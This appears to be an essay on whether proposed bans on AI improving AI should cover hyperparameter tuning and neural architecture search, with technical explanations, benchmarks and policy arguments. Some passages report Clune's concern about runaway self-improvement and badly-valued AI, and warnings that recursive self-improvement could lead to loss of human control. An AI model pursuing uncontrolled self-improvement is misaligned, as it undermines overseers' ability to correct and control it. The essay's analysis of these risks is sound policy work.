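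In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor observe that "AI development already relies heavily on AI" and expect automation to grow gradually, without a single moment at which self-improvement arrives. They allow that methods might improve without limit, but they think the benefits and risks come mainly from deployment, which depends on how fast organizations, regulators and users can change. They favor auditing and monitoring over human approval of every step, because a person who must approve everything tends to approve without checking. This could happen to someone asked to approve every learning rate in a hyperparameter search.

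Narayanan returned to the subject in a keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). If a company announces that its AI has built its own successor, this might mean that a language model proposed many small changes to the architecture or the data, and that software tested them and kept the ones that worked. Narayanan calls that "glorified hyperparameter search" and notes that AutoML has existed for a long time. At the other extreme, the company might have replaced the creativity of the worldwide research community. The comparison with AutoML is incomplete, because the language model makes up its own candidates, while an engineer lists those for a learning-rate search.

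Narayanan expects near-term self-improvement to bring possibly large gains in speed and efficiency, because software can check those automatically. Scher and colleagues fear these efficiency gains because they let more capable models fit under a compute cap. The two sides could therefore agree on the forecast and still disagree about the ban. Scher and colleagues consider a sufficiently capable model dangerous as soon as someone trains it. Narayanan thinks the obstacles to transformative effects lie outside the lab, as with new medicines, whose clinical trials can take 10 to 15 years. However, Narayanan holds to the normal-technology framework only until some discontinuity occurs, and names recursive self-improvement as a possible cause of one.

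Kapoor and Narayanan's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a 2026 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, deals mostly with misuse and limits on releasing models, but its test also applies to research bans. Kapoor and Narayanan ask for stronger justification the more a measure acts on harms that have not occurred, burdens people who are not responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal government. A ban that a legislature passes does not bypass normal government, but it is precautionary, and the engineer with the photo tuner would clearly bear a burden for a risk that others create. They also ask supporters of such measures to say where they would stop, and predict escalating demands if supporters can't.

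### A path to general AI

I. J. Good's 1965 argument that machines could design ever better machines is a reason to worry more about tuners. Choosing learning rates and laying out networks are part of designing a machine, so AutoML already does some of the work Good had in mind. But his argument does not apply directly to tuners, because the intelligence explosion he described begins only when a machine outdoes people at every intellectual task, and random search outdoes them at one. Anyone who wants to restrict AutoML on Good's grounds has to show how automating individual tasks would lead to such a machine.

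In *AI-GAs* (2019), Jeff Clune, then at Uber AI Labs and the University of Wyoming, starts from a pattern in the history of machine learning, in which researchers design something by hand and later find that a learned version works better. For years they wrote programs to detect edges and textures in images, but from about 2012 networks that learned their own features outperformed those programs. Clune expects the same to happen to the methods of machine learning themselves. The result would be an AI-generating algorithm, which starts from simple ingredients and learns to produce general AI.

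Such an algorithm needs three things: automated search for architectures, automated search for learning algorithms, and automated creation of the environments in which agents learn. The first two are AutoML. Clune lists good hyperparameters, learning rates and optimizers among the building blocks that an algorithm could discover for itself. Clune also suggests that Bayesian optimization, a standard tuning method, could serve as the outer loop if researchers adapted it to much larger searches. Biological evolution is evidence that the approach can succeed, since a simple, unintelligent process eventually produced human minds.

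The third ingredient was the least developed in 2019. Clune's group had built POET, a program that generates obstacle courses for simulated agents, keeps the courses that are neither too easy nor too hard, and copies the best available agent into each new one. The group had also trained networks to generate training data for other networks. A student network learned to recognize handwritten digits four times faster from this artificial data than from real examples, although the generated images were unrecognizable to people.

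Clune favors this research and wants more of it, but says it is more dangerous than building AI by hand. By definition, it tries to start "a runaway process" that ends in intelligence greater than our own. Clune thinks a sudden jump in AI capability is unlikely any time soon but could happen if someone combines the last missing ingredient with enough computation. A scientist could start an experiment one night and find the next morning that it had worked. The resulting AI might also have bad values, particularly if it developed through violent competition in a simulated world. Clune published anyway, reasoning that technology usually does more good than harm, that society will probably take the fastest path to AI whatever anyone says, and that people should know the risks in advance. Some people Clune consulted disagreed with the decision.

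Clune does not call for a ban on learning-rate searches. He says that no amount of computation spent training a program to recognize images will suddenly produce a mind, so tuning a cat-and-dog classifier does not raise that concern. The stronger reason for caution is that a law exempting "AutoML" by name would cover both that tuning and a project to combine all three of Clune's ingredients, and the second might begin as an extension of the first.

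Clune's forecast has held up only in part. He expected automated search to replace the hand design of architectures over the coming years and decades, and in 2019 architecture searches held records on standard image tests. But people designed the transformer, which *AI as Normal Technology* notes has been the dominant architecture for most of the past decade. The labs still treat full recursive self-improvement as a serious possibility, and Anthropic warns that it might raise the risk of people losing control of AI systems.

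### What the disagreement turns on

Much of the argument comes down to six narrower questions, and people who share a view of bans do not always answer them alike.

The definition of AI matters most for ControlAI's rule, which depends on how the program doing the improving was made. It matters much less for Scher and colleagues' restriction on research, which would apply even to research that a person does by hand.

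Whether a search space confines the result depends on how much the space can express. Drexler is reassured that people define the space. POET's space contained little except gaps, stumps and rough ground, but Clune wanted its successors to be able to generate any learning environment, and people would have defined that space too.

The Beijing statement treats copying as a red line. Drexler classes population-based training, which relies on copying, as ordinary hyperparameter search. In POET, copying helps keep the process going because a skill learned on one course can make another solvable.

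The older fear of a program that rewrites itself centers on self-reference, but Drexler and Clune both think AI could advance very far without it. Drexler describes tools that improve one another, and Clune's outer loop could stay the same throughout, much as natural selection did while it produced brains.

Drexler argues that optimizing a system for a task keeps its abilities focused on that task. If so, a fixed objective protects people. Clune in effect replies that programs routinely meet their objectives in ways that surprise the researchers who set them. Clune also imagines an AI-generating algorithm whose only fixed goal is to pass the Turing test, and which would stop once it had produced general AI.

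Narayanan treats AutoML's long record as a reason not to be startled when a company says that its AI improved an AI. Clune describes a sudden jump, in which the same amount of computation does little of interest until the final ingredient is added. The years before such a jump would also look uneventful, so AutoML's record doesn't rule one out.

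## Whether a hyperparameter tuner counts as an AI

ControlAI's rule against AIs improving AIs applies only if the program making the improvements is an AI, as does the disclosure duty in the federal monitoring bill. Some hyperparameter tuners are a few lines of code that pick numbers at random, while the newest are language models that can read the training script before suggesting a value. Any of them could run the engineer's overnight search, and they might well find the same learning rate.

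### Grid search and random search

In grid search, the engineer lists a few values for each hyperparameter and the program tries every combination. Trying five learning rates with four penalty strengths takes 20 runs. Each further hyperparameter multiplies the total, so grids soon become impractical. In *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (2012), Bergstra and Bengio tuned one type of network with 32 hyperparameters. A grid with just two values for each would have taken more than four billion runs.

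Random search draws every value at random from a range that the engineer sets. It usually works better than a grid, because only a few hyperparameters matter much for any one data set and nobody knows beforehand which. Suppose nine runs cover two hyperparameters, and only the learning rate matters. A three-by-three grid tries three learning rates, three times each, while random search tries nine different ones. The gap widens with more hyperparameters. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) points out that with 60 runs and six hyperparameters, a grid has room for about two values of each. Random search tries 60 values of each. Bergstra and Bengio found that, on small neural networks, eight random runs did at least as well as earlier grid searches that averaged 100 runs.

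A short calculation shows why a modest number of runs is often enough. If a fraction $p$ of the possible settings is good enough, each random draw misses them with probability $1-p$, so the chance that at least one of $T$ draws succeeds is

$$1 - (1-p)^T$$

The chance that 60 random draws include at least one of the best 5% of settings is $1 - 0.95^{60} \approx 0.954$. For the fifty-run photo search, the chance is 92%. These chances do not depend on the number of hyperparameters. However, the best 5% is measured within the range the engineer chose, so if that range is poor, those settings may be poor too. The chance that 60 draws include one of the best 1% of settings is only 45%.

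Random search does not learn. It draws every setting from the same distribution, regardless of earlier results, and uses the results only at the end, to pick the best setting. Given the same range and random seed, it would try the same learning rates on a cat classifier as on a frontier language model. Random search therefore clearly falls outside a ban on AI improving AI.

Ignoring past results also makes random search inefficient. In the experiment with 32 hyperparameters, Bergstra and Bengio compared random search with researchers who had tuned the same type of network partly by hand, looking at earlier results before choosing new values. The researchers needed 41 runs on average. Random search with 128 runs found a worse model on three of the eight data sets and a better model on only one.

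### Bayesian optimization

Bayesian optimization automates what those researchers did by hand. *Practical Bayesian Optimization of Machine Learning Algorithms* (Snoek, Larochelle and Adams, 2012) traces the approach to a 1978 paper by Jonas Mockus and two colleagues, and adapts it to problems where each trial is a full training run.

The tuner starts with a few trials, often at random settings, and records the validation loss of each. It then fits a Gaussian process to the results. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, in this case over all the curves that might connect the learning rate to the loss. It rests on the assumption that similar settings give similar losses, and a formula called the covariance function makes "similar" precise. For a single hyperparameter $x$, a common choice is

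$$k(x, x') = \theta_0 \exp\left(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

The length scale $\ell$ controls how far apart two settings can be before a trial at one reveals little about the other, and $\theta_0$ controls how much the loss varies overall. (Snoek and colleagues prefer a slightly different formula, because this one assumes unrealistically smooth curves.)

Once these numbers are fixed, the prediction for an untried setting is plain algebra:

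$$\mu(x) = m + \mathbf{k}(x)^{\top} (K + \nu I)^{-1} (\mathbf{y} - m\mathbf{1})$$

Here $\mathbf{y}$ lists the past losses, $m$ is a baseline loss and $\nu$ allows for noise. The matrix $K$ holds the covariances among the past settings, and $\mathbf{k}(x)$ holds those between the past settings and the new one. The prediction is the baseline plus a weighted sum of the differences between the past losses and the baseline. A second formula gives a standard deviation $\sigma(x)$, which is small near past trials and large far from them.

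The tuner next has to choose between settings that look good and settings it knows little about. A standard way is to compute the expected improvement, the average amount by which a trial would beat the best loss so far, counting a failure to beat it as zero. Snoek and colleagues give the formula as

$$\text{EI}(x) = \sigma(x)\,\big[\gamma \, \Phi(\gamma) + \phi(\gamma)\big], \qquad \gamma = \frac{f_{\text{best}} - \mu(x)}{\sigma(x)}$$

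where $f_{\text{best}}$ is the best loss so far, $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and $\phi$ is its density.

Suppose the best loss so far is 0.31 and the choice is between two learning rates. Candidate A has a predicted loss of 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.01, and candidate B has a predicted loss of 0.33 with a standard deviation of 0.06. For A, $\gamma = 1$, and

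$$\text{EI}(A) = 0.01 \times (1 \times 0.841 + 0.242) \approx 0.011$$

For B, $\gamma = -0.02/0.06 \approx -0.333$, and

$$\text{EI}(B) = 0.06 \times (-0.333 \times 0.369 + 0.377) \approx 0.015$$

The tuner tries B because B could beat the current best loss of 0.31 by a wide margin, even though the model predicts that it will do worse. B has only a 37% chance of beating 0.31, compared with 84% for A, but A would probably not beat it by much. If B's loss turns out to be 0.36, the tuner adds that result to its data, refits the Gaussian process and recalculates. Most of the uncertainty about B is then gone, so A is likely to be the better choice of the two. The tuner repeats this cycle until the budget runs out.

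Snoek and colleagues tested the method on nine hyperparameters of an image network that an expert had already tuned carefully. The expert's settings gave an error of 18%, matching the best published result. The tuner's settings gave 14.98%, with a learning rate a hundred times smaller.

*Google Vizier* (Golovin, Solnik and colleagues, 2017) describes how Google turned the method into an internal service. By default, Vizier used a Gaussian process with expected improvement for searches of under a thousand trials. It could also reuse earlier searches by fitting one Gaussian process to the oldest search, another to the first one's errors on the next search, and so on. By 2022 Vizier had thousands of users, according to *Open Source Vizier* (Song, Perel and colleagues, 2022).

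Tuners can also save computation by stopping bad trials early. One of Vizier's rules ends a trial if its best result so far is worse than the median of completed trials' running averages at the same point. Golovin and colleagues found that this made random search two to three times faster and almost never stopped the trial that would have given the best result. Hyperband (2017) starts many trials on a small budget, drops the weaker ones and gives the rest more. BOHB (2018) does the same but uses a model of past trials to propose the starting settings. Hyperband with random draws, like random search, doesn't use past results to choose new settings, so early stopping alone gives little reason to call a tuner an AI.

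### Tuners that are trained models

A Gaussian process starts each new search almost from scratch unless someone supplies earlier results. Some newer tuners are large pretrained models. OptFormer, from 2022, is a transformer trained on records of past tuning runs.

TabPFN is a transformer for data in tables, one of a family called prior-data fitted networks. *α-PFN* (2026) explains how developers train these networks. They write a recipe for generating artificial data sets, show the network part of each one, and train it to predict the rest. In a tuner, the trained network takes the past trials as input and predicts the results of untried settings in a single pass, with no gradient descent. *GIT-BO* (2025) replaces the Gaussian process with TabPFN, so the tuner doesn't have to refit anything between trials.

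Language models can tune hyperparameters with even less preparation. LLAMBO, which *Reproducibility Study of Large Language Model Bayesian Optimization* (2025) examines, replaces both the Gaussian process and the expected-improvement rule with a prompted language model. Given a description of the data and the search space and a list of past trials, the model proposes new settings and estimates how well they would do. LLMTuna, a tool released with *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), can also give the model the training code and notes on how the hyperparameters behave.

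Benchmarks from 2026 give conflicting results on how well language models tune hyperparameters. In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) gave nine methods 24 hours each to tune 14 hyperparameters of a small language model. They measured loss in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. TPE, a type of Bayesian optimization that models good and bad past settings separately, reached 0.9768. The best language-model method that kept to the same 14 hyperparameters reached 0.9862, and random search reached 0.9873. Many trials crashed because the settings needed too much memory. TPE crashed in 11% of trials. The two LLAMBO versions crashed in 48% and 61%, about as often as random search, although their prompts listed earlier crashes.

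The best result, 0.9739, came from a hybrid in which Claude Opus 4.6 intervened in about 30% of the trials of CMA-ES, an evolutionary search method. In a run with a smaller language model, CMA-ES proposed batch sizes of 61 and 133,143. The language model changed them to 64 and 131,072, which are powers of two and suit the hardware better, and the trial produced the best score of that run so far. CMA-ES uses only settings and scores, so it had no direct information about which sizes suit the hardware.

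Language models do much better than standard search methods when trials are very few. *AgentHPOBench* (Huai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) allowed five trials on each of 30 tasks from published research code. On its scale, 0 matches the starting settings and 1 matches the published result. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.407 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.305, compared with 0.018 for a version of BOHB, −0.034 for random search and −0.113 for TPE. The comparison favors the language models, because they also received logs and a description of the task, and five trials are very few for any statistical method. The benchmark also scored the last trial instead of the best one, and random search is no more likely to end on its best trial than on any other.

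In *A Closer Look at Agentic BBO*, Chen, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested a language-model agent that can write and run its own code between trials. On hyperparameter tuning, the agent scored 0.554, compared with 0.519 for the same model without that ability, 0.432 for a Gaussian process and 0.273 for random search. A stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, had only a small lead over the Gaussian process on a single tuning task, scoring 0.617 to its 0.585.

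The language model's knowledge seems to matter most at the start of a search. Chen and colleagues let the agent run the first part of a search and then switched to TuRBO, a type of Bayesian optimization that concentrates on promising regions. Across several kinds of task, the combination scored 0.570, the agent alone 0.569 and TuRBO alone 0.475. *When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?* (2026) attributes the language model's early lead on tabular data to its good default settings. The model's own proposals added at most 0.4 percentage points, and an ordinary tuner with the same defaults caught up within a few trials. Good defaults can't fully explain the agent's advantage in Chen and colleagues' tests, because every method there was given the same initial results.

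### Is a fitted Gaussian process a found system?

The ban in *A Narrow Path* covers a tuner only if it is a found system, meaning an AI produced by mathematical optimization rather than written by people. TabPFN, OptFormer and language models qualify because gradient descent produced their weights. A Gaussian process is harder to classify because people wrote its formulas, but the tuner usually sets the numbers in them by optimization.

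There are very few such numbers. Snoek and colleagues count $D+3$ for a search over $D$ hyperparameters: a length scale for each, plus the overall variation, the noise and the baseline. A search over the learning rate alone has four, and their nine-hyperparameter search had twelve. Tuners usually choose the values that make the past results most probable, which is an optimization problem. On a literal reading, the fitted model comes from mathematical optimization, so the tuner contains a found system.

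Snoek and colleagues recommend a different approach, which makes the literal reading hard to defend. Their tuner draws many plausible sets of values at random, calculates the expected improvement under each, and averages the results, instead of picking one best set. Nothing in that step optimizes the model's numbers, so the literal reading would ban the ordinary version and allow this one. The averaging version performed better in their tests. *On the Brittleness of Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Gaussian Process Hyperparameter Optimization* (2026) draws the same distinction between a single estimate and a distribution over values. An engineer could switch from one to the other with a small code change, which would make the tuner neither more nor less dangerous.

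ControlAI could answer that the definition covers only systems whose behavior nobody designed. That reading would exclude the Gaussian process, even when the tuner fits it by optimization, because a length scale has a plain meaning and an engineer can work out from the formulas why the tuner preferred B to A. Nobody can explain a large network's choices from its weights in this way. This reading seems closer to the purpose of the rule, but legislators would have to write it into the statute, because "comes from mathematical optimization" also describes a straight line fitted to data.

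TabPFN is a found system on either reading, yet in *GIT-BO* it does the same job as the Gaussian process, predicting a loss and an uncertainty for each candidate. The definition would therefore allow one tuner and forbid another that might recommend the same learning rate. It also does not clearly cover tuners written by a language model. Chen and colleagues had a language model write tuning programs in advance, and these scored 0.501 on new tasks, against 0.451 for a standard Gaussian process. People did not write the programs, but mathematical optimization did not directly produce them either. The finished programs can run without the language model, so a regulator would have to treat writing the tuner, and not only using it, as the improvement.

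### Learning, generality and understanding

Other definitions could classify a system by what it does instead of where it came from. They could test whether a tuner learns, whether it can do anything besides tuning, or whether it uses the meaning of the task. Which tuners count as AI would depend on the test.

| Tuner | Learns from past trials | Can do work other than prediction or search | Uses the meaning of the task |
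|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | No | No | No |
| Gaussian process | Yes | No | No |
| TabPFN-based tuner | Yes, with fixed weights | No | No |
| Language model | Yes, with fixed weights | Yes | Yes |

A test based on learning would cover almost every tuner except grid and random search. The Gaussian process gets better at predicting losses as trials come in, and Vizier's stack carried what it learned from one search to the next. Golovin and colleagues ran 30 successive searches of six trials each and found that the stack's results were 37% as far from the best possible result as random search's. A definition of AI as software that infers its outputs from data, an idea central to the European Union's AI Act, could be just as broad.

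A language model would count as well if the law did not require its weights to change. When Huai and colleagues hid the results of the intermediate trials from one model, Qwen3-32B, its score fell from 0.148 to 0.052, so it was learning something from them within the conversation. A narrower test could cover only tuners that developers trained beforehand. That would exempt an ordinary Gaussian process and still cover the language model, but it would also cover TabPFN, which can do little except fill in tables.

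Generality needs a careful definition because people can apply even an ordinary tuner to very different problems. Golovin and colleagues used Vizier to improve a recipe for chocolate chip cookies, with the amounts of butter and cayenne as settings and taste tests as the score. The same code could tune a neural network because it only had to choose numbers and receive a score. It could not bake the cookies or notice that the recipe needed an ingredient nobody had listed. A useful test of generality would measure the range of actions a system can take rather than the range of problems people can give it.

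By that standard, a language model is general even when its only job is to pick a learning rate. It can move from choosing settings to changing the design without anyone building a new system, which a Gaussian process can't do. The standard may still look excessive, since Ferreira and colleagues found that language models kept to a fixed list of hyperparameters did worse than TPE. But when they gave one of those models, with 27 billion parameters, a different prompt and let it rewrite the training program, its result improved from 0.9904 to 0.9814. Claude Opus 4.6, also editing code, reached 0.9770, almost level with TPE.

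Understanding is the hardest of the three to define, but Chen and colleagues ran an experiment that could serve as a practical test. On six real-world tasks, they replaced the names of each task and its settings with anonymous labels. Restoring the names raised the agent's average score from 0.465 to 0.595. The same change would make no difference to a Gaussian process, which works only with the numbers. When they also added specialist knowledge about each task, the average fell to 0.569.

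If understanding were the legal test, a lab could escape the ban by hiding the names and accepting worse results, even though the language model could still search. In *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026), three language models did worse than CMA-ES on artificial mathematical functions, where there is no task to understand, and they stayed close to their best guesses even when told to act as Bayesian optimizers. But the agent that Chen and colleagues tested had coding tools, and it beat CMA-ES by 0.661 to 0.484 on functions from the same family. Without the names, it could still analyze past trials with its own programs.

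The range of actions therefore seems the best of these tests for a ban aimed at AI doing AI research. It excludes the Gaussian process and TabPFN and includes the language model, whichever learning rate each picks. It would also cover some harmless uses, such as a lab connecting a language model to LLMTuna, where the model can only return values for listed settings in a fixed format. Such limits reduce what an agent can achieve. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), agents that could only run standard tuners over the existing settings recovered a small fraction of the unrestricted agents' gains. A law could exempt a language model that works under such limits, but the exemption would then depend on how tightly the search space confines the model.

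## Whether a search space drawn by people limits the result

One argument for exempting AutoML from a ban is that a search can return only what its designers allowed for. The engineer's overnight search cannot return a learning rate outside the range the engineer set, so the engineer approved every possible outcome in advance by setting that range. This argument is hard to fault for a single learning rate. It is harder to apply to neural architecture search (NAS), where people still write the list of options but the options combine into more networks than anyone could inspect.

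### Three ways to search for a network

Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, used a recurrent neural network, called the controller, to design other networks. The controller made its choices one at a time, taking earlier ones into account. It designed networks for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Their layers were convolutions, which slide small filters across the image. In the basic version, the controller chose a filter height and width of 1, 3, 5 or 7 pixels each, and 24, 36, 48 or 64 filters, which allows 64 kinds of layer. It also chose which earlier layers fed into each new one.

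Another program then built the network, trained it, and measured its accuracy on held-out photographs. That accuracy (cubed, in practice) was the controller's reward. With $\theta$ for the controller's weights, $c_{k,t}$ for its $t$-th choice in designing network $k$, and $R_k$ for that network's reward, each update moved $\theta$ in the direction

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} (R_k - b) \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log P\big(c_{k,t} \mid c_{k,1}, \dots, c_{k,t-1};\, \theta\big)$$

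Here $m$ is the number of networks in a batch and $b$ is a running average of past rewards. Choices become more likely if they led to an above-average network and less likely if they led to a below-average one.

The search trained 12,800 networks, 800 at a time, on 800 graphics processors (GPUs). White and colleagues say it took two weeks, while a later Google paper gives three to four weeks. The best design it found had an error of 4.47%. Zoph and Le then added 40 filters to every layer by hand, which cut the error to 3.65%. The best comparable human design had an error of 3.74%, and a human design with an extra trick had 3.46%.

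Most of the computing went into training each candidate from scratch, after which its weights were thrown away. *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* (Pham, Guan and colleagues, 2018) introduced a method called ENAS that avoids this. Every candidate is part of one large graph containing all the possible operations and connections. Each operation in the graph has one set of weights, shared by all candidates that include it. Training alternates between updating the shared weights on candidates that the controller proposes and updating the controller while those weights are fixed. One consumer GPU took 11.5 hours to find a design with an error of 2.89%.

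ENAS got this result by designing a small block of operations, called a cell, and stacking copies of it to make the network. The result also depended on cutout, a training trick that blanks out a square patch of each photograph. Without cutout, the error was 3.54%, not much better than Zoph and Le's 3.65%.

Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, removed the controller. A choice between operations is all or nothing, so it has no gradient. DARTS replaces the choice with a blend. Every connection in the cell computes all the operations on the menu $\mathcal{O}$ and adds up the results, weighted by a score $s_o$ for each operation $o$:

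$$\bar{o}(x) = \sum_{o \in \mathcal{O}} \frac{\exp(s_o)}{\sum_{o' \in \mathcal{O}} \exp(s_{o'})}\; o(x)$$

If there were two operations, with scores of 1 and 0, the blend would be 73% of the first and 27% of the second. Because a small change in a score makes a small change in the output, gradient descent can adjust the scores. DARTS alternates between adjusting the scores to lower the validation loss and adjusting the weights to lower the training loss. This is the two-loop problem from hyperparameter tuning, except that the outer loop updates after every inner step rather than after training finishes. At the end, DARTS keeps the strongest operations, discards the rest, and trains the resulting network from scratch. Four one-day runs on a single GPU gave an error of 2.76%.

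### A billion cells that nobody inspected

A DARTS cell has two inputs, which are the outputs of the two cells before it, and four nodes. Each node takes two of the results available so far. The first node has two to choose from and must take both. The second chooses two out of three, which it can do in 3 ways, the third has 6 ways, and the fourth has 10. That makes $1 \times 3 \times 6 \times 10 = 180$ wiring patterns. Each of a node's two connections then carries one of seven operations, so a node has $7^2 = 49$ possible pairs of operations. The number of cells is

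$$180 \times 49^4 = 1{,}037{,}664{,}180 \approx 10^9$$

A network uses two cell designs, one that preserves the size of the image and one that shrinks it. Each cell has about $10^9$ possible designs, so there are about $10^{18}$ possible networks, though some are duplicates because different choices can produce the same graph. At one per second, a person would need 33 years to check every design for one cell and 34 billion years to check every pair.

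People approved the rules that define the search space, but they could not have inspected all the designs those rules allow. Search programs also inspect few of them. When Zoph and Le used their controller to design networks that process text, it tried 15,000 of about $6 \times 10^{16}$ possible designs, or about one in four trillion.

A person can reasonably approve a rule without looking at each case. An engineer who allows any learning rate between 0.0001 and 0.1 has not considered 0.0237 specifically, but knows roughly what happens on either side of it. Architectures have no such obvious ordering, but people can still sample them. Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, drew 214 random networks from the DARTS space and trained each fully on CIFAR-10. The worst reached 96.18% accuracy and the best 97.56%. If the draws are independent, the chance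 that one more random network would fall outside that range is about 2 in 215, or just under 1%.

That is better grounds for approval than reading the list of options in the search space. But a search looks for exceptions instead of drawing at random, and 1% of $10^{18}$ still leaves $10^{16}$ networks that could lie outside the range.

### How much the space contributes

The narrow range in Yang and colleagues' sample makes it unclear what the search programs had achieved. Researchers test this with two baselines, which *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) distinguishes. Random sampling keeps the first network it draws, while random search, as in tuning, keeps the best of many.

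In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, Li and Talwalkar (2019) ran random search in the DARTS space. Their program trained one set of shared weights, as ENAS does, but on randomly chosen candidates. It then used those weights to score thousands more random candidates, and the designs that scored best went on to full training. They also tested the methods on the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text, using perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next word.

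| Method | What picks the candidates | Image search cost | CIFAR-10 error | Penn Treebank perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le | A trained controller | 800 GPUs for two to four weeks | 3.65% | 62.4 |
| ENAS | A trained controller, with shared weights | 1 GPU for 11.5 hours | 2.89% | 55.8 |
| DARTS | Gradient descent on blended operations | 1 GPU for 4 days | 2.76% | 55.7 |
| Li and Talwalkar | Chance, with shared weights | About the same as DARTS | 2.85% | 55.5 |

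Random search came within a tenth of a percentage point of DARTS on images and slightly beat it on text. The lead on text is not robust, because a second run with different random seeds gave a worse perplexity of 56.5. Li and Talwalkar could not reproduce the ENAS result on text. None of the twelve NAS papers they checked from leading conferences provided everything needed to repeat its experiments exactly.

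The comparison is awkward for ControlAI's rule, which could cover a search by Zoph and Le's trained controller but not a random search of the same search space.

In *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search*, Yu, Sciuto and colleagues (2019) compared search methods with a weaker baseline, random sampling with no selection. Over ten runs on CIFAR-10, random networks averaged 96.48% accuracy, while DARTS, ENAS and NAO averaged between 96.62% and 96.86%. On text, random sampling beat DARTS and NAO and came very close to ENAS. Pham and colleagues had earlier reported a much bigger gap on CIFAR-10, with 6.77% error for random cells and 3.54% for ENAS, but they had tried only one random pair of cells.

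Yang and colleagues compared networks found by eight search methods with the average random network from each method's search space, using five image datasets. In 13 of the 40 comparisons, the networks found by search did worse. The largest gain on CIFAR-10 was 0.69 percentage points, while changes to training, such as cutout and longer runs, made a difference of more than three points. Yang and colleagues also built a deliberately poor search space by replacing the efficient operations with plain ones, and average accuracy changed by only 0.18 points.

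If an average network in the search space already scores 97%, most of that score must come from what the networks have in common. Networks in the DARTS space share the four-node cell, the plan for stacking cells, the set of candidate operations and the training procedure, all of which people chose. The search contributes only the difference between the network it found and an average one.

This evidence supports the case for exemption, but it changes the argument. People had done most of the designing before the search began, even though they had not individually approved a billion cells. They could do this because they already knew what a good image network looked like.

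A well-drawn space can still contain better designs than a search has found. The weak results were partly due to poor searches. Yu and colleagues trained all 32 designs in a very small space of text networks and found no correlation between their true ranking and their ranking under shared weights. On image networks, the same search methods beat random sampling by a significant margin once each candidate had its own weights. *Neural Predictor for Neural Architecture Search* (2019) shows that random search also falls short in NASBench-101, a space of 423,624 small image networks whose results are all known. After training 2,000 of them, random search averaged 93.66% accuracy, while the best network in the space scored 94.18%. The people who drew that space had approved its best network without knowing which one it was or how good it would be.

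### Searches inside language models

Architecture search is now used to make language models run more efficiently. *LLMForge* (2026) applies it to models for small devices, taking the hardware into account. *Nemotron-Flash* (Fu, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a project at the chipmaker NVIDIA, searched for language models that respond quickly.

Fu and colleagues narrowed the space by experiment before any search began. Attention, the transformer's central operation, compares each word with all the earlier ones, so it slows down as the text gets longer. Several substitutes need less computation. Fu and colleagues trained models with 500 million weights using a range of these operators, alone and in pairs, and kept three: attention and two substitutes called Mamba2 and DeltaNet. They also limited each model to at most three types of block, for its early, middle and late layers. The search could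 set only the mix of operators in each block, the number of ordinary feed-forward layers, and how often each block repeated.

The search was evolutionary. It trained a first population of designs briefly, picked strong ones that met the speed target, changed one feature of each, trained the altered copies briefly, and dropped the oldest designs from the population. Short training works as a guide because designs that lead early mostly lead at the end, with a rank correlation of 88.8%.

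The winning design scored 51.04% on a set of commonsense tests, compared with 50.38% for the best model built from a single substitute and scaled to about the same speed. As with the image networks, this is a modest gain over a strong human starting point, and the winning pattern of alternating operators resembles hybrids people had already built. The finished Nemotron-Flash-1B generated text 45.6 times as fast as the similar-sized Qwen3-0.6B when handling many requests at once, but that speedup comes from the choice of operators and other engineering as well as the search.

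NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026) describes a search on a much larger model, a parent with 120 billion weights. NVIDIA wanted a version that would fit on a personal machine. The parent's 40 mixture-of-experts layers each contain 512 small subnetworks, called experts, and send each word to only a few of them. For each of these layers, the search chose how many experts to keep and how wide to make them. The method is close to DARTS. A small network called a router blends the options, and gradient descent adjusts the blend. One part of the objective rewards matching the parent's predictions, and another penalizes missing the target size.

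NVIDIA sorted the experts by importance first, so each option keeps the most important ones and drops the rest. Every candidate is therefore a cut-down piece of the parent. The finished model uses five different expert counts and four widths. Even a menu with just those entries gives 20 options per layer and

$$20^{40} \approx 10^{52}$$

possible models, though most would miss the size target. The chosen one has 74 billion weights. After further training to recover lost accuracy, its average over nine benchmarks was 54.74, compared with 57.58 for the parent, a loss of 4.94%.

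The number of designs in a search space is evidently a poor measure of how narrow the space is. NVIDIA's space has vastly more designs than the DARTS space, but all of NVIDIA's are reduced copies of a model that people had already built and tested. Pham and colleagues found that ENAS did worse when it designed whole networks, from a space of $1.6 \times 10^{29}$, than when it designed cells, from a space they put at about $10^{11}$.

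### The same menu at two scales

A search space limits the form of the result. The DARTS search space contains convolutions and pooling, which summarizes patches of the image, but not attention, so DARTS could not have produced a transformer, however long it ran. NVIDIA's search could not have added a layer. A narrow search space therefore protects against results of a wholly unexpected type.

The menu does not by itself determine how capable the resulting model is, because capability also depends on things the menu leaves out, such as model size and training data. Suppose a search chooses attention, Mamba2 or DeltaNet for each of 24 layers, which allows $3^{24}$ designs, or about 280 billion. An engineer could use this menu to design a toy model with ten million weights, trained on children's stories, and a leading lab could use the same file, unchanged, for a frontier model trained on trillions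 of words. Whichever designs the searches pick, the engineer gets a toy and the lab gets a very large language model. If writing the menu counts as approving the results, the engineer and the lab have approved models of very different capability by writing the same menu.

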